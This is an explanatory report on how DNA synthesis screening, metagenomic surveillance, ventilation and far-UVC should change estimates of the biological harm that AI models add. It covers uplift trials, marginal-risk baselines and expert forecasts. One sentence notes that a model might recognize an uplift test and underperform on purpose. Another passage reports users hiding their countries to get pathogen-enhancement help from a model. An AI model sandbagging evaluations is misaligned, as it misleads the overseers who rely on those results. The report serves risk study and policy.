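# How Physical Biodefenses Should Change AI Biosecurity Threat Models

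## AI uplift, biological threat models and the four defenses

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from creating, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents deliberately or without authorization. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes it from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. General-purpose AI models have complicated biosecurity because they can now answer specialist biology questions for anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers released some recent models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices create biological weapons.

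An AI model is only one factor in whether a biological attack happens and how many people it harms. An attacker still has to obtain physical material, and a pathogen still has to spread from person to person, often through shared indoor air. Four defenses address these physical steps regardless of which AI model the attacker used: screening of synthetic DNA orders, genetic surveillance of samples such as wastewater, ventilation and filtration, and far-UVC, a form of germicidal ultraviolet light.

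### Threat models and the chain of stages

A biological threat model describes who might cause harm, by what broad route, how likely they are to succeed and how bad the result would be. Analysts often lay out the route as a chain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on regulating a protein-design model, uses the term "biorisk chain" for the series of steps a malicious actor must complete to carry out an attack.

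Published chains differ in detail, but five broad stages are enough for policy. Someone forms the intent to cause mass harm, acquires a harmful agent, and releases it. The agent then spreads from person to person, and authorities and the public notice and respond. Failure at any of the first three stages ends the attack, so the chance of a release is the chance that someone tries, multiplied by the chances that they succeed at acquiring the agent and then at releasing it. Spread and response determine how large the outbreak becomes. A defense can therefore reduce harm by making an outbreak less likely or by making it smaller.

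In a threat model, who the attacker is matters as much as the route. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mostly information and troubleshooting from AI, while remaining limited by their lack of expertise and the physical work. Organized groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into working capacity. States gain less in relative terms because they start with more, though a modest improvement for a well-equipped team could still matter a great deal. A single figure for AI risk hides these differences, and Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report results separately for each kind of user.

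### Uplift, capability thresholds and safeguards on the model

Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's or group's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. The comparison is with what they could do without the model, so a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers try to measure this with uplift studies, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. Chan and colleagues instead define "capability uplift" as an AI system's ability to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, so their term describes the system rather than the change in a user's chance of success. The evidence so far suggests larger gains on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work.

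A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compared four ways of drawing such a line. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes:

- capability thresholds, which name something the model can do;
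- compute thresholds, which cap the processing power that goes into training;
- outcome-based thresholds, which describe a harmful scenario and ask how far the model would contribute to it;
- risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm.

Developers have mostly chosen the first kind. With small variations, their policies are based on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

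A capability threshold measures only what the model can do, so it leaves out defenses such as ventilation and DNA screening, which a risk threshold would account for automatically because they change the likelihood or severity of harm. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability is the less direct measure but defends it as easier to test. Its brief also recommends that judgments of real-world feasibility consider downstream protections, many of them unrelated to AI, but it doesn't specify how developers should count them.

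Crossing a threshold triggers model-level safeguards, which are measures applied to the AI system itself: training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content), limiting who can use sensitive features, and protecting the weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the other safeguards. Frontier developers have committed to researching, implementing and sharing such measures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). These safeguards also restrict legitimate science. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps protein design and other research-biology capabilities out of general access in its most capable model, although the same capabilities could speed drug development.

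A safeguard should reduce marginal harm, which is the expected harm that a model adds given everything else in the world, including existing defenses. To see how this differs from uplift, suppose that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak without a model and a 3 in 1,000 chance with one, and that the outbreak would kill a million people. In this hypothetical case, the uplift is 2 in 1,000 and the marginal harm is 2,000 expected deaths. If cleaner indoor air halves the size of any outbreak, the uplift stays the same but the marginal harm falls to 1,000 expected deaths. If DNA screening instead stops half of all attempts, the two chances fall to 0.5 and 1.5 in 1,000, and the marginal harm is again 1,000 expected deaths. This assumes that screening stops the same share of attempts with and without a model, an assumption that would need to be justified in a real estimate. A test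 of the model's knowledge would give the same result with cleaner air, with screening, or with neither.

### The four defenses

**Synthesis screening** acts at the acquisition stage, before a harmful agent exists. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA from commercial makers, and screening means that the maker checks both the order and the customer. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a control point because it turns a digital sequence, however it was designed, into a physical molecule. Screening is a check on a supply chain rather than a physical barrier like a filter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarizes a roundtable of more than 50 experts, accordingly places it "midstream", between safeguards on AI models upstream and outbreak detection and response downstream. It belongs with the other three defenses because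 it also lies outside the AI model and works the same way whichever model a customer has consulted.

**Metagenomic surveillance** detects pathogens after they have begun to spread. An ordinary laboratory test looks for the genetic signature of a pathogen already identified. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can find pathogens nobody was looking for, for instance by searching for sequences that grow more common week after week. The UK Health Security Agency runs such a programme, mSCAPE. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* presents it as relevant to AI-designed pathogens, though the agency did not build it for them. Sequencing does not block infections itself, so its value depends on whether people believe the warning and how they respond. According to the Federation of American Scientists, false alarms from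 BioWatch, an older US programme for detecting releases in cities, undermined trust and complicated rapid response. Natural microbes often set off those alarms.

**Ventilation and filtration** reduce spread by lowering the amount of exhaled pathogen that people breathe in. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filtration passes indoor air through a material that traps particles. Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour, the volume of air that enters a room in an hour divided by the room's volume. Equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) extend this scale to filters and disinfecting light, so one figure can describe how fast any combination of the three clears pathogens from a room.

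**Far-UVC** also limits spread. It is ultraviolet light of roughly 200 to 235 nanometers, which lamps shine into occupied rooms to inactivate airborne pathogens. Older germicidal lamps use longer wavelengths that can injure skin and eyes, so installers aim them above people's heads. Proteins absorb far-UVC so strongly that it barely gets past the outermost layer of skin or the film of tears on the eye, so people may be able to work under it safely.

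### Delay, detect, defend

The idea of treating such different measures as parts of one plan owes much to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) argued that cheaper DNA synthesis and the spread of laboratory skill would put pandemic-scale harm within reach of many thousands of people, and that vaccines could not arrive fast enough to be the main protection. "Delay" covers deterrence and steps that keep dangerous information and material out of reach, including synthesis screening, which Esvelt classes as "physical denial". "Detect" means untargeted sequencing at places such as airports. "Defend" means preventing infection, with protective equipment for essential workers and buildings in which disease does not easily spread. Delay comes first because it gives time to build the other two, though it does not solve the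 problem.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, published a later version, *The Four Pillars*, in 2025. It is a backup plan for when prevention has failed, so it doesn't cover synthesis screening. The pillars are personal protective equipment, "biohardening" (physical barriers and sterilization, including air filters and far-UVC), early detection, and rapid medical countermeasures such as vaccines. The paper argues that the first three should work even against threats nobody has predicted, whereas a defender who prepares for named pathogens one at a time can never be sure the list is complete. Any pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which makes it possible to detect.

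The essay sets a rough target for detection, which is to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have been infected. If infections double every three days, a month allows ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth, so the pathogen has to be detected by the time about 0.1% of people have been infected. Snyder-Beattie thought the first three pillars might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, later drew on both schemes for a stack of four defenses, "Delay, Detect, Withstand, and Combat".

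| Defense | Stage where it acts | Delay, detect or defend | Pillar | What it depends on during an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthesis screening | Acquisition | Delay | None | A maker that checks the order and refuses it |
| Metagenomic surveillance | Spread, by way of response | Detect | Detection | Officials and a public who act on the warning |
| Ventilation and filtration | Spread | Defend | Biohardening | Equipment already running |
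| Far-UVC | Spread | Defend | Biohardening | Lamps already installed and switched on |

### Passive and active defenses

Esvelt further divides "defend" into active and passive defenses. Active defenses, such as respirators and rapid tests, need people to adopt them willingly, so they should work best in a frightening pandemic, when people want protection. Passive defenses prevent infections while people go about their ordinary lives, so they also work against a pathogen that much of the population does not take seriously or has not yet heard of. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a draft posted on an online forum, argues that people are lazy and make mistakes, and that widespread far-UVC could in theory end an outbreak without anyone learning that it had started.

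There is also an economic argument for passive defenses. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, roughly $2,000 per worker. Anything that suppresses a new pandemic in offices and schools would also suppress everyday infections, so employers might pay for it even if they never consider biological weapons. If that is right, passive defenses could become common for reasons unrelated to AI, and threat models would have to be updated as they spread.

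The forum draft, whose author had worked on far-UVC and admits to a possible bias, also lists objections: no law of physics prevents vaccines from arriving much faster than they do now; preventing an outbreak is better than defending against one; and most people in the field want several layers of defense, so the dispute is over how to divide the money. Passive defenses need no action during the emergency, but somebody has to buy, install and maintain them years earlier, which seems more important for threat models than these objections. Even a very good lamp does little for a country if only one building in a thousand has one, so how much a defense helps depends first on coverage, the share of the relevant orders, people or shared indoor air that it reaches.

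Strong defenses might also reduce intent, the first stage of the chain, by persuading would-be attackers that an attack would fail. A RAND report that Owens covered in August 2026 treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence for this reason. Esvelt is more doubtful about deterring the people who worry him most, those who want mass death for its own sake. He thinks that only a credible demonstration that every method open to them will fail could deter them, and that no country can offer one yet. An estimate that credits a defense with deterrence needs separate evidence of that effect.

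### Two open questions

The empirical question is how much the four defenses, at the coverage they have now or could plausibly reach, change the harm that an AI model adds. If they change it a lot, the policy question is whether a model's safeguards should depend on how widely the defenses have spread. Such a rule, called a conditional threshold, could spare researchers some restrictions when the world is well defended and require more of developers when it is poorly defended. It would also make a model's safety depend on equipment and institutions that its developer does not control. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in both disease surveillance and model safeguards, which is compatible with either answer to the policy question.

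Events in 2026 have made both questions pressing. In August, *Science* published work in which researchers used AI to design new viruses, which are harmless to people because they infect only bacteria. In the autumn, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) described five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Meanwhile, synthesis screening has been moving from voluntary industry practice toward government action in the United States, with parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand (Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

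## Setting the baseline: how much harm a model adds

Revising a threat model starts with a baseline, which is an estimate of the risk an AI model adds before counting any reduction from defenses. Without one, an analyst can't say how much a screening law or cleaner indoor air reduces that risk. Published baselines are rough, and some of the most quoted figures compare two unlike situations, so the analyst has to check what each one compares.

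### Attempts, chance of success and harm

The usual starting point is a product of three numbers:

R = N × p × H

R is the expected harm in a year, N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm if it does, normally counted in deaths. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this form to compare the thresholds of different AI companies. If a model raises the chance of success by an amount Δp and changes nothing else, the harm it adds is:

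N × Δp × H

The chance p is the product of the chances of passing each stage of the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out everything that follows. An AI model that made planning foolproof would double p, but only from 0.05% to 0.1%. Researchers tend to report uplift as a ratio (here, 2), while the formula uses the difference (here, 0.05 percentage points). Anterola and colleagues warn that when there is more than one way through a stage, the chance of passing it is at least as high as the chance by the easiest way. A defense that blocks only one way therefore lowers p by less than its own success rate suggests.

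The short form also assumes that the model doesn't change N or H, but it might. More people may attempt an attack once it looks feasible, which would raise N, and a model that helped someone design a worse pathogen would raise H. In those cases, the analyst has to calculate the whole product with and without the model, then take the difference.

None of the three numbers comes from observation. In cybersecurity, as Anterola and colleagues point out, analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and tests on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for such checks, and the paper gives no value for N or H in biology. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the news site Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard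 to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. An estimate of R is therefore a set of stated judgments, but it is still useful because it shows which judgment a new trial or a new defense should change.

### Three meanings of "marginal"

The word "marginal" causes more trouble than the arithmetic. The harm that a model adds depends on what the analyst compares it with, and people use the word for three different comparisons:

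- **With no AI:** what could the attacker do with the internet, textbooks and their own skill?
- **With other available AI models:** what could the attacker do with the models they can already use, including any they can download?
- **With a world whose defenses are in force:** how much harm would the model add once screening, surveillance and cleaner air have had their effect?

To measure a model's marginal harm, an analyst must assume that the attacker would otherwise use either no AI or other models. Under either assumption, the analyst can count defenses or leave them out, so one model can have four different marginal harms.

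Take a notional case with 10 attempts a year and 100,000 deaths per success. The chance of success is 0.1% with no AI, 0.3% with the best model already available and 0.4% with a new model. The defenses in force remove 60% of the expected harm, whatever tools the attacker used. The new model then adds this many expected deaths a year:

| Compared with | Defenses left out | Defenses counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
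| No AI | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Other available models | 1,000 | 400 |

All four figures are correct, but switching between them without saying so can mislead readers. A developer that published 3,000 last year and 400 this year might credit the whole drop to better defenses. Better defenses account only for the drop from 3,000 to 1,200. The remaining drop, from 1,200 to 400, comes from changing the comparison, which does not make the world safer.

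A subtler mistake is to take the harm with the model in the defended world and subtract the harm without AI in the undefended one. In this example that gives 1,600 minus 1,000, or 600, which is not in the table. If the defenses removed 80% of the harm, the same subtraction would give 800 minus 1,000, and the model would seem to save 200 lives a year when the defenses actually save them. With those defenses, there would be 200 expected deaths without AI and 800 with the new model, so the model would still add 600.

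Another problem with comparing each model with its rivals is that small increases in risk add up. If five releases in a row each raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, each adds 1,000 expected deaths compared with the one before, and together they add 5,000, a total that no single developer's assessment would show. This comparison still suits a decision about one release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. The comparison with no AI suits decisions about public defenses, which have to deal with the combined risk from all models. A threat model can include both figures if they are labeled. Companies have not settled on one comparison. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

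### A framework with a step for existing defenses

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for estimating marginal risk. They wrote it for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but little in it is specific to them. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
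2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without the model.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk, given that existing risk and those defenses.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework's example of an existing defense is the email filter, which catches fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. DNA synthesis screening and clean air also work the same way whether or not an attacker had help from a model. The framework separates the defenses society has (step 3) from those it could build (step 5), and a threat model needs to do the same. A government plan to fit far-UVC lamps in schools belongs in step 5 until the lamps are on, and entering it in step 3 would overstate existing protection.

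Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse, covering fraud, cyberattacks, biosecurity and other harms, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make them wrong. They attributed much of the disagreement over open models to people analyzing different steps of the risk and making assumptions about the rest.

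The framework leaves "marginal" ambiguous. Its definition covers risk "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", which includes two of the comparisons above without choosing between them, and the paper encourages analysts to try several baselines. The paper also acknowledges that the framework is not a rule for deciding whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the model's benefits against its risks.

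### What uplift trials have measured

Uplift trials are the main source of evidence on Δp. Researchers give one group a model and the internet and another group the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do. The trials therefore use the "no AI" comparison.

Early studies found that models gave little help, but they tested models that developers have long since replaced. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain in accuracy, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of plans written with and without a model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence from that period and described the studies as early-stage, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency.

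Later planning trials found that models helped more. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan, which biodefense experts then graded. Participants using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. Anterola and colleagues collected later results from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In Anthropic's expert trials, scores with the model were 1.82 times those without it for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just under the company's preset twofold mark. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the ratios were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. The results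 may also understate how much a model can help if it recognizes the test and underperforms.

The newest cards in that collection date from April 2026. OpenAI called the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 "modest". Anthropic reported that, with its Mythos Preview model, graders found no single plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic's result is a reason not to put the trial ratios into the formula unadjusted. A plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work, and if both plans contain a fatal error, Δp is zero. These results also predate Fable, which Anthropic released to the public two months after Mythos Preview, so they set no upper limit on what current models can do.

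Laboratory trials come closer to measuring how much harm a model adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one made public so far, funded by the Frontier Model Forum and the pandemic-prevention group Sentinel Bio. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

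Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference is far from statistically significant. On one of the three tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of significance.

Δp may still differ from zero. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that interval runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 9. People with AI were also further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked,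 so more time might have produced a gap in completions.

Whatever the right figure is, it covers only part of p. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and they set the tasks separately, so participants didn't have to combine them into one project. A participant who succeeded had shown some of the skills for one stage of the chain. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models have appeared since the summer of 2025 and novices' ability to get help from them will probably change.

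Gains on computer-based work are much larger than those in the laboratory trial. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This difference has revived an older argument about what stops people from making biological weapons.

### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

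Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many analysts have treated it as a barrier that a chatbot cannot lower, because nobody learns a manual skill by reading about it. If they are right, p stays small for novices however much information a model gives them.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down laboratory steps that specialists supposedly pass on only in person. From these cases they derive a list of factors that make a technical project succeed and that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus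 from synthetic DNA, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person.

This argument doesn't show that a person given accurate guidance can follow it. Hong and colleagues tested that with newer models, and most of their novices failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by. Unlike experts, novices often can't recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model's score on an expert's test may be a poor measure of its value to a beginner.

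The same trial also contains evidence that tacit skill may be less of a barrier. Growing cells should have depended most on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, far more than the researchers expected. Anthropic saw something similar in a 2024 pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The pilot found no uplift, but the internet-only participants did so well that the company began to doubt how much tacit knowledge holds people back. Success was much rarer in the trial's cloning task, where the models often gave wrong answers about sequences and reagents. The problem there seems to have been bad information, which better models could correct.

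Jasper Götting of the biosecurity group SecureBio questions the idea of tacit knowledge. After OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test designed to probe hands-on knowledge, Götting suggested to Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to hold all the scattered facts in their heads. A language model can hold those facts without that experience.

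The evidence supports a middle position. In mid-2025, most novices still could not complete the hands-on work within eight weeks, partly because they got bad advice, and advice is improving. Anterola and colleagues likewise treat the physical and tacit barriers as real for now but eroding, and recommend that analysts monitor them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous capability will emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear threshold. A threat model should therefore date its figure for laboratory success. It should also treat novices and trained people separately, since most of the experts that Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, whom none of these laboratory trials tested.

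### Expert forecasts of the added risk

Trials cannot supply N or H, so analysts turn to forecasts for a complete estimate. Three are especially useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put similar questions to 77 people before and after they learned the result of the laboratory trial. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled attacks by individuals or very small groups and had six experts and five top forecasters supply their own numbers. Righetti is also a senior author of the laboratory trial.

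| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance with more capable AI | What the AI is assumed to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | Match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test |
| Parry and colleagues, median respondent | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | Raise novices' success in a repeat of the trial from 5% to 25% |
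| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | Enable a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and help plan an attack |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.1% | 0.6% | The same |

The forecasts put the added risk between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points a year. This agreement makes the added risk look better known than it is, because the forecasts cover different events, assume different capabilities, and are each very uncertain. For example, Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%.

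The survey's 0.3% is the experts' unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever progress in AI they expected by then and is not the risk in a world without AI. Most of them expected little relevant progress, and thought that models would match top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their own panel later that year, the median was again 0.3%. The panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that an analyst should not multiply a baseline by five each time a model passes a test.

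The survey's most encouraging result is that safeguards lowered the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. This was in a separate scenario, in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% and the 1.5%, which comes from a different scenario, but omits the 1.25%. A hurried reader could therefore wrongly conclude that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

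The 0.4% also depends on a package of measures. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Major economies would have to legally require synthesis companies to screen both customers and orders. Screening is the only defense in the package that works outside the model, since surveillance, ventilation and far-UVC were not included. Because the 0.4% reflects all the measures together, it can't be used to estimate what screening would achieve alone.

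The Forecasting Research Institute accurately describes the package as bringing the risk back close to baseline, but this comparison has the same mismatch as the notional example. The 0.4% forecast is for a world with both the AI capability and the new safeguards, while the 0.3% forecast is for a world where neither is assumed. Mandatory screening would presumably stop some attackers who never use AI, so the risk with the safeguards but without the capability should be below 0.3%. In that case, AI adds more than the 0.1 percentage point difference between the two forecasts. The institute's summary includes no forecast for safeguards without the capability, so we don't know how much more.

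Counting only epidemics above 100,000 deaths also leaves out some of the benefit of outside defenses. If cleaner air cut an outbreak from five million deaths to two million, the yearly chance of passing 100,000 would not change. These forecasts cover N and p but record H only as whether deaths exceed that threshold, so an analyst who wants to credit ventilation or far-UVC needs a separate estimate of deaths.

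Parry and colleagues' surveys offer a check on how much of the total risk depends on laboratory skill. Their respondents' median forecast was that 27% of the trial's participants with AI would succeed, but only 5% did. After learning this, those who answered both surveys lowered their median forecast of a major outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought that a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would imply roughly double the risk, 0.7%, and that a trial in which half of participants succeeded would imply a risk of 1.3%. Both answers roughly fit a model in which a third of the forecast risk rises and falls with novices' laboratory success. The rest would come from other sources, including skilled attackers and accidents, which the survey's definition of "human-caused" also covers. The respondents were not asked for this breakdown, so it is only a rough inference, but it shows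 why the whole of R should not be multiplied by a trial's uplift ratio.

Righetti's estimate is the easiest to revise because it shows each step. In it, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. The reviewers' medians rise from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti keeps the deaths per epidemic fixed, so the whole increase comes from changes in N and p. N rises because Righetti assumes that, among capable people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, the share who would try roughly doubles. Analysts who use only N × Δp × H would miss this part of the increase. If AI also helps discover new viruses, the estimate reaches 50,000 deaths a year.

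Righetti labels these figures "pre-mitigation", meaning that they assume no defenses beyond those already in place. The model assumes that about a third of people in most groups, and two-thirds of biologists with doctorates, would still be caught or stopped, and Righetti counts DNA synthesis screening among the existing defenses. The estimate of deaths per epidemic presumably assumes today's buildings. Subtracting the full effect of screening and ventilation from the 14,000 would therefore count some of that effect twice.

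A baseline needs a date and an estimate of how much each defense already reduced the risk on that date, so that analysts count only later changes. Suppose screening stops 20% of attempts at the baseline date and a new law raises this to 50%. The share of attempts that get through falls from 80% to 50%, so the law reduces the expected harm by three-eighths. An analyst who ignored the existing screening would overstate the reduction as half.

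## Estimating what DNA synthesis screening prevents

To replace the hypothetical 20% and 50% in that example with real numbers, an analyst has to estimate how many harmful orders would reach a supplier that screens, how often the supplier would notice them, and what it would do next. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many would reach such a supplier. Suppliers have done well at noticing harmful orders in recent tests, but there is little evidence about what they do afterward.

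### From order to decision

When a customer orders DNA, the supplier's software compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's publications and institutional affiliations, and whether the customer appears on a sanctions list. If either check raises a doubt, an employee decides whether to fill the order, ask for more information, refuse, or alert the authorities. Software alone can't make this decision well, because many flagged orders are innocent. For example, people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need genetic material from dangerous pathogens.

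DNA suppliers do not all screen against the same list. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy that the Institute for Progress (IFP) published with staff of the funder Sentinel Bio, found that no government had issued a standard detailed enough to settle which sequences suppliers should flag. Gavi points out that software that looks for resemblance to known hazards may also struggle with a design unlike any of them. Researchers are therefore working on tools that also predict what a sequence would do.

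Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would cost a fifth of the price of the cheapest orders. A supplier that skips the check can undercut one that doesn't, while the benefit of careful checking goes to the public.

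### Why screening changes the value of a model's advice

Screening can lower an AI model's marginal harm without changing the result of any uplift trial, because advice is less useful to someone who cannot get the material. However, it affects only attempts that depend on buying synthetic DNA. IFP thinks that almost all ways of engineering a pandemic pathogen require such a purchase, and reports that Sentinel Bio and its partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of control without finding one as promising. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that rules focused on synthetic DNA leave other routes open, and calls screening necessary but only one measure among many (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing coverage in *Science*). A threat model should state what share of attempts by each kind of attacker it assumes would need a commercial order, since a well-equipped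 organization depends less on outside suppliers than a novice does.

Researchers can't use past attacks to determine how much DNA synthesis screening prevents, because IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

### Coverage, detection and follow-up

For attempts that do depend on an order, the share that screening stops is roughly:

S = C × D × F

C is coverage, the share of harmful orders that would go to a supplier that screens. D is detection, the chance that such a supplier flags a harmful order. F is follow-up, the chance that a flagged order ends in a refusal. D applies only to orders sent to suppliers that screen, and F only to orders they flag, so an analyst should not take D from a survey that includes suppliers that never screen, because C already accounts for them.

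If coverage is 40%, detection 97% and follow-up 75%, screening stops 29% of harmful orders. Perfect detection would raise that only to 30%, whereas doubling coverage would raise it to 58%. An analyst can infer little about how much screening prevents overall from a supplier's excellent test score if most harmful orders would go elsewhere.

### What tests of detection have found

The best public figures on detection come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly test that began in August 2025. Suppliers receive 1,000 sequences and label each one "flag" or "no flag". NIST grades their answers on 400 of the sequences, half of which should be flagged. As of July 2026, the median supplier had caught 96.75% of the sequences that should be flagged and had labeled 97.88% of all graded sequences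 correctly.

To pass, a supplier must exceed 95% on the first measure and 75% on the second. The second requirement is needed because a supplier that flagged everything would catch every hazard but would be right only half the time and would overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

The suppliers in these tests volunteered and knew they were being tested. Their results are good evidence of what screening software can do when run properly, but weak evidence of how well other suppliers screen routine orders. The results also need updating as standards change. NIST built its published benchmark from sequences 200 letters long and is now revising it to use sequences of 50, the length at which screening begins under the new US policy.

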